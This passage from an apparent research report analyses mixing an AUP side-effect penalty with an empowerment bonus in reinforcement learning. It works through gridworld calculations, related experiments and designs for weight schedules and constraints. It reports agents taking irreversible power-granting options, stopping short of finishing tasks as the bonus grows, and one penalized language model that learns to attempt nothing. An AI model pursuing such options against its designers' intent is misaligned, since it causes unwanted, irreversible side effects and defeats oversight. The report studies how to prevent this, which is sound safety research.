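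Turner proves that the AUP penalty and the penalized reward both eventually converge in a world with finitely many states and actions. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, by Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, proves that a mixture of task reward and empowerment has a single set of optimal values. If the empowerment estimate also converges to its true value, the combined reward converges, and Q-learning should find the same policy as it would with exact values. But Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which both terms discourage.

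### The nearest experiments

Leibfried and colleagues tested two ways of mixing empowerment with task reward on simulated robots. In the first, a single policy learns to earn the reward and to be empowered at the same time. In the second, which is closer to β · E(s), a separate policy learns empowerment, and an ordinary learner receives the result as a bonus. They chose the weights on two tasks, multiplying the task reward by 10 and empowerment by 0.1, and kept them for all the others. In the second method, they also clipped the bonus at 20 before weighting it.

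Early learning improved on three pendulum tasks and on some of the harder walking tasks, but the bonus did not always help the ordinary learner. Leibfried and his co-authors had expected this, because a task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment. In one of their gridworlds, for example, the goal has low empowerment because reaching it ends the episode. They thought the most promising next step was to use schedules that shift the weights during training.

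In the closest experiment with a bonus and a penalty in one reward, *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) trained a robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. The hand received a reward of 1 for succeeding and a penalty for sudden increases in force. With only these two terms, it learned to avoid touching anything, because it encountered the penalty long before the reward.

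A curiosity bonus for surprising movements did not solve the problem, because the hand explored unusual poses but seldom touched the block. A bonus for errors in predicting the penalty worked. The hand learned to press gently about as fast as a hand with no penalty learned to press at all. The researchers confirmed the result on a real hand, with three runs per method. A bonus can therefore keep a penalty from suppressing useful behaviour, but here it had to reward the behaviour being suppressed. An empowerment bonus might not do that, since the options it rewards may have nothing to do with the task.

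Huang and her co-authors also reduced the curiosity bonus on any step with a severe penalty. A designer could do the same with the empowerment bonus, but it would make little difference in the example with the key, because nearly all the bonuses come after the one step that AUP penalizes.

Two other papers come close to this combination. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) adds empowerment to a goal reward as a safety bonus, which can make an agent choose a longer, more open route over a short one through a tunnel. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) subtracts a penalty for irreversible changes from a reward that may include an exploration bonus, though not specifically empowerment.

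A penalty can fail badly on its own. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a language model to prove theorems and penalized each proof step that the proof checker rejected. With no reward for finishing a proof or making progress, success fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was to attempt nothing. When they added a credit for good steps, two runs still collapsed, but the third reached a 100% success rate.

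The same kind of penalty worked well when combined with a reward for the outcome. In a test with shell commands, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode, while the agent took about three times as many productive actions. Task success was low with or without the penalty, at around 10 per cent. These penalties came from fixed rules that a program could check, so they avoided the estimation error of learned auxiliary values. The balance is harder to hold for an AUP agent with a sparse task reward, because doing nothing is never penalised and estimation errors make every other action look worse.

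### Into states with untrained auxiliary values

The bonus pushes the agent toward places with many options, where its auxiliary Q-values may have had little training. Suppose its estimate of the value of waiting in L is exact, but its estimate for taking the one-time key is only a fraction f of the true value. The penalty then depends on f as follows (calculated for this report, with the scale term).

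| Share of the key's value learned | AUP penalty | Gains-only penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00λ | 0 |
| Half | 0.40λ | 0.05λ |
| Three quarters | 0.29λ | 0.17λ |
| All | 0.41λ | 0.41λ |

An AUP agent whose estimates start at zero is at first penalized too much, because it treats values it hasn't learned yet as losses. A gains-only penalty starts at zero and grows with the cube of f, so halfway through learning the break-even ratio is about 14,500 instead of 1,814. A neural network's estimates need not start at zero, and if they are nearly the same for taking the key and for waiting, neither penalty deters the agent.

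An agent that takes a key without penalty can then reach the next one, which is even further from its training data. In the series of twenty keys, where each key doubles the number of rooms, an agent that picks at random among the rooms and the next key gets the first five keys in about one episode in 76,000 (calculated for this report). Auxiliary values trained on random behaviour would therefore be based on almost no data about the later keys. If training continues, these values eventually become accurate, but by then the agent may have taken keys that it can't give back.

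### Better skills, a larger bonus

The agent's effective empowerment in H rises as it learns to reach more of the sixteen rooms, and the break-even ratio for the one-time key rises with it. At λ/β = 1,000, the agent leaves the key alone until it can reach seven rooms from H. Once it takes the key in every episode, it practises in H much more often, learns the remaining rooms and soon has the full 4 bits of empowerment. Deterring it then requires a ratio above 1,814, although a designer who tested the weights early in training would have concluded that 1,000 was enough.

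Better skills can also stop the agent from finishing its task. With β = 1/2,500 and λ = 0.75, an agent next to the goal earns 0.25 for finishing. If it can bring about five different outcomes from where it stands, the bonus for staying is worth 0.23, so it finishes. Once it learns to bring about a sixth, the bonus rises to 0.26 and it stays, even though the task and the weights are the same (calculated for this report).

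### Out of states it could learn from

The penalty can also keep the agent's estimates of empowerment low. An agent that expects a large penalty for taking the key rarely enters H, so it does not learn the skills it could use there, and the classifier gets few examples for learning to tell those skills apart. If the estimated empowerment of H is close to zero, taking the key appears to reduce the agent's empowerment by about one bit, in addition to incurring the penalty.

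The difference in practice is large. In the last 2,000 episodes of training in the AUP gridworlds, one action in five is random. An agent that prefers not to take the one-time key still takes it by chance in one episode in twenty, so it visits each of the sixteen rooms about 6 times. An agent that prefers the key visits each room about 106 times. Both figures are this report's own calculations and assume one room per visit.

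For a dangerous key, this looks like success, but it depends on the agent's ignorance. If exploration or a lower λ brings the agent into H more often, its skills improve and the bonus grows. For a harmless tool, the same process keeps the agent from ever learning what it could do with the tool.

Training on the combined reward could therefore end in either of two ways with the same weights. If an agent happens to take the key often enough early on, it becomes skilled and keeps taking it; otherwise it stays unskilled and avoids the key. Averages over training runs would hide this split. Li and Shi's runs with a penalty and a credit also split between collapse and perfect success, though through a different mechanism.

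### Freezing the estimates and scheduling the weights

Freezing the auxiliary values before the agent learns its task, as in *SafeLife*, keeps the penalty fixed during learning but makes errors in those values permanent. The values also have to cover the states that the agent will visit later. In the task with devices that create cells at random, the agents first practised on an easier task, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports training the encoder and auxiliary network on both tasks. An agent with an empowerment bonus would need similar preparation, with a stage in which it seeks empowerment without a penalty while training its auxiliary values. This is safe enough in a simulator, but in the real world the agent would have to take the actions that the penalty is meant to discourage in order to learn to avoid them.

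The designer can freeze the bonus too, for example by estimating it from recorded data with the method of Garg and colleagues. Their method is meant to estimate potential empowerment, so the bonus would not rise as the agent improved, but it would still be unreliable wherever the recordings were sparse or one-sided.

A compromise is to update the estimates at intervals, which slows the drift but does not prevent it. Huang and her colleagues calculated their penalty-based curiosity bonus from a copy of the predictor that they refreshed every 1,000 iterations. In simulation they also withheld the bonus for the first 20,000 training steps, until the predictor was more accurate.

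Starting with a high λ and lowering it, as Turner and colleagues advise, works less well when the estimates are learned. A high λ at the start deprives the agent of experience, so the designer chooses how far to lower λ while the agent's skills are still poor, and may stop at a value that no longer deters the agent once those skills improve. The *SafeLife* schedule instead starts with a low λ and raises it. An agent with the bonus would use the early period, when λ is low, to learn to take keys as well as to learn its task.

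If the bonus is faded out steadily, it still outweighs the penalty for most of the fade, although the final reward contains only the task and the penalty. With λ = 0.67 and β falling linearly from 0.01 to zero, the agent has a reason to take the one-time key for the first 96 per cent of the fade (calculated for this report). If every episode restarts in L, the agent can unlearn this habit afterwards. An agent that learns without resets will already have the key by then, and the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to give the key back.

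### Common scales and separate value estimates

Another remedy is to divide each term by a running measure of its typical size, so that a weight of 1 has roughly the same effect on both. Some evidence supports this. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that normalizing the task reward slightly improved results with a novelty bonus on Atari games. Li and Shi normalize their step-level signals separately from the outcome reward, so that neither dominates the other. In a file-editing task, combining the two into a single return doubled the number of episodes the agent needed.

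For AUP, though, the typical size of the penalty depends on how well the agent behaves. Suppose the agent takes a one-time key once every hundred steps, and errors of 1 per cent in the auxiliary values add 0.011 to the unweighted penalty for every other action. The root-mean-square penalty is then 0.043. If the agent stops taking keys, this falls to 0.011, and dividing by it makes the penalty for each harmless action almost four times as large (worked here). So as the agent learns to avoid real penalties, it is penalized more and more for estimation errors. Dividing the bonus by its running average causes a similar problem, because a state with 4 bits of empowerment eventually gives an agent that stays there no more reward than a state with 1 bit would.

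Huang and her colleagues trained separate critics, networks that estimate future reward, for the task, the penalty and curiosity, then added their outputs. They chose this for stability but did not test it against a single critic. Separate critics let a designer see which term is driving the agent, and an abrupt change in one estimate does not disrupt the others.

Separate critics can also use different discounts. If the bonus critic uses 0.9 while the task and penalty critics keep 0.996, the break-even ratio for the one-time key falls from 1,814 to 66. The agent with 1 bit of empowerment next to the goal gives up 9β by finishing instead of 249β. Together, these two reductions raise the upper limit on β from about 1/2,060 to about 1/75 (calculated for this report).

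With separate discounts, the agent no longer maximizes any single return. When it is far from a state with many options, that state's short-horizon bonus hardly counts, so the agent may plan to pass through the state on the way to the goal. Once it arrives, the bonus is immediate, and the agent may stay. Turner's convergence proof assumes a single discount, so it does not cover this case. Separate discounts also don't solve the problems caused by untrained auxiliary values or by skills that are still improving.

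### Constraints and learned multipliers

Chen and colleagues let the agent follow a bonus only as long as doing so does not reduce the task reward. They train a task-only policy and a mixed policy that also pursues the bonus, and require the mixed policy to earn as much task reward as the task-only one. In the mixed policy's objective, a multiplier α raises the weight on task reward from 1 to 1 + α. When the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus matters less, and when it earns more, α falls.

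In a small navigation test, α fell while the agent was still searching, levelled off when it found the goal and then rose. The main test covered 61 Atari games and used random network distillation as the bonus, which rewards novelty, measured by how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network. With a fixed weight on this bonus, a run had a 49 per cent chance of beating a run without it, so the bonus didn't help on average. With the learned multiplier, the chance was 65 per cent. The learned multiplier also beat steadily fading out the bonus 59 per cent of the time. During training, α rose in most games but fell in some, and a single fixed schedule could not have matched both patterns. With another curiosity bonus, the gains were less consistent.

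For the combined reward, the effect of the constraint depends on what counts as task reward. If the designer leaves out the AUP penalty, the agent can take a key that doesn't affect the task without breaking the constraint. If the designer includes the penalty, the mixed policy has to do as well on the penalized task as an agent with no bonus. With β = 0.01 and λ = 0.67, α must reach about 26 before the agent gives up the one-time key (calculated for this report). After that, the bonus only guides exploration and breaks ties, much like the shaped bonus. This is probably the best published method for a designer who wants the bonus to do only that. It still relies on the estimated penalty, so errors in the auxiliary values in H also make the constraint wrong.

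A designer could instead put the constraint on the penalty and adjust λ during training:

new λ = max[0, λ + η × (average unweighted penalty per episode − budget)],

where η is a small step size. When the agent exceeds the budget, λ rises until it stops. The designer then needs no break-even ratio, because λ climbs as the agent's skills and bonus grow.

But someone has to choose the budget. Huang and her colleagues rejected a limit on total force because setting one requires knowing in advance how much force the task needs. With AUP's scale term, finishing a task uses 1 unit and taking the one-time key uses only 0.41, so any budget that lets the agent finish also lets it take the key when it doesn't finish. A gains-only penalty avoids this because finishing uses none of the budget. Even then, a budget of 0.2 limits only the average across episodes, so the agent can take the key in almost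 half of them. With errors of 1 per cent, about 35 harmless moves would use up the same budget (worked here).

Adjusting λ based on damage that people observe would avoid errors in the auxiliary values. But λ would rise only after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. This method also assumes that people can recognize the damage, whereas AUP is meant for side effects that the designer failed to list.

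### A test with the key

The key example has only eighteen states (L, H and sixteen rooms), so it is small enough to test all this directly. A researcher could train an agent on it with thirty random auxiliary functions and an empowerment estimate from learned skills, holding λ at 0.67 and varying β so that λ/β runs from 10 to a million, doubling at each step. For each run, the researcher would record whether the agent takes the key in its last hundred episodes, with exploration switched off. They would repeat this for both versions of the key, several discounts, one-step and two-step empowerment, and different sample sizes for the estimator.

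The calculations in earlier sections predict where the agent should stop taking the key. The figures below assume one-step empowerment, the scale term, exact auxiliary values and, in cases with an estimator, an ideal InfoNCE critic.

| Key | Agent's and auxiliary discount | Samples per empowerment estimate | Predicted λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered once | 0.9 | exact value | 66 |
| Offered once | 0.996 | exact value | 1,814 |
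| Offered once | 0.996 | 256 | 1,790 |
| Offered once | 0.996 | 8 | 1,020 |
| Stays available | 0.9 | exact value | 315 |
| Stays available | 0.996 | exact value | 214,000 |

The researcher should test each setting in four versions: both terms exact, only the bonus learned, only the penalty learned, and both learned. If the switch happens at the predicted ratio when at least one term is exact, but at a different ratio when both are learned, the cause is the interaction between the two learned estimates. The researcher should do at least twenty runs per setting and report each one separately, since an average of 50 per cent could mean that half the agents always take the key and half never do.

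To measure how much the agent's history matters, the researcher could also start some agents with λ/β far above the predicted value and slowly lower it, and start others far below that value and raise it. With exact values, both groups should switch between taking and leaving the key at the same ratio. If skills and avoidance reinforce themselves, agents that start with a high ratio will have had little practice in H, so they should begin taking the key only at a much lower ratio than the one at which practised agents stop taking it. Another test would add a goal that ends the episode, to see whether the agent stops finishing as its skills improve.

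The natural next step is the 5 × 5 gridworld with a key that Ji and colleagues used. They computed potential empowerment there numerically, so the researcher could compare the learned bonus with a correct value. The key in that world stays available, but the researcher could make it a one-time opportunity by removing it as soon as the agent leaves the key's square without taking it.
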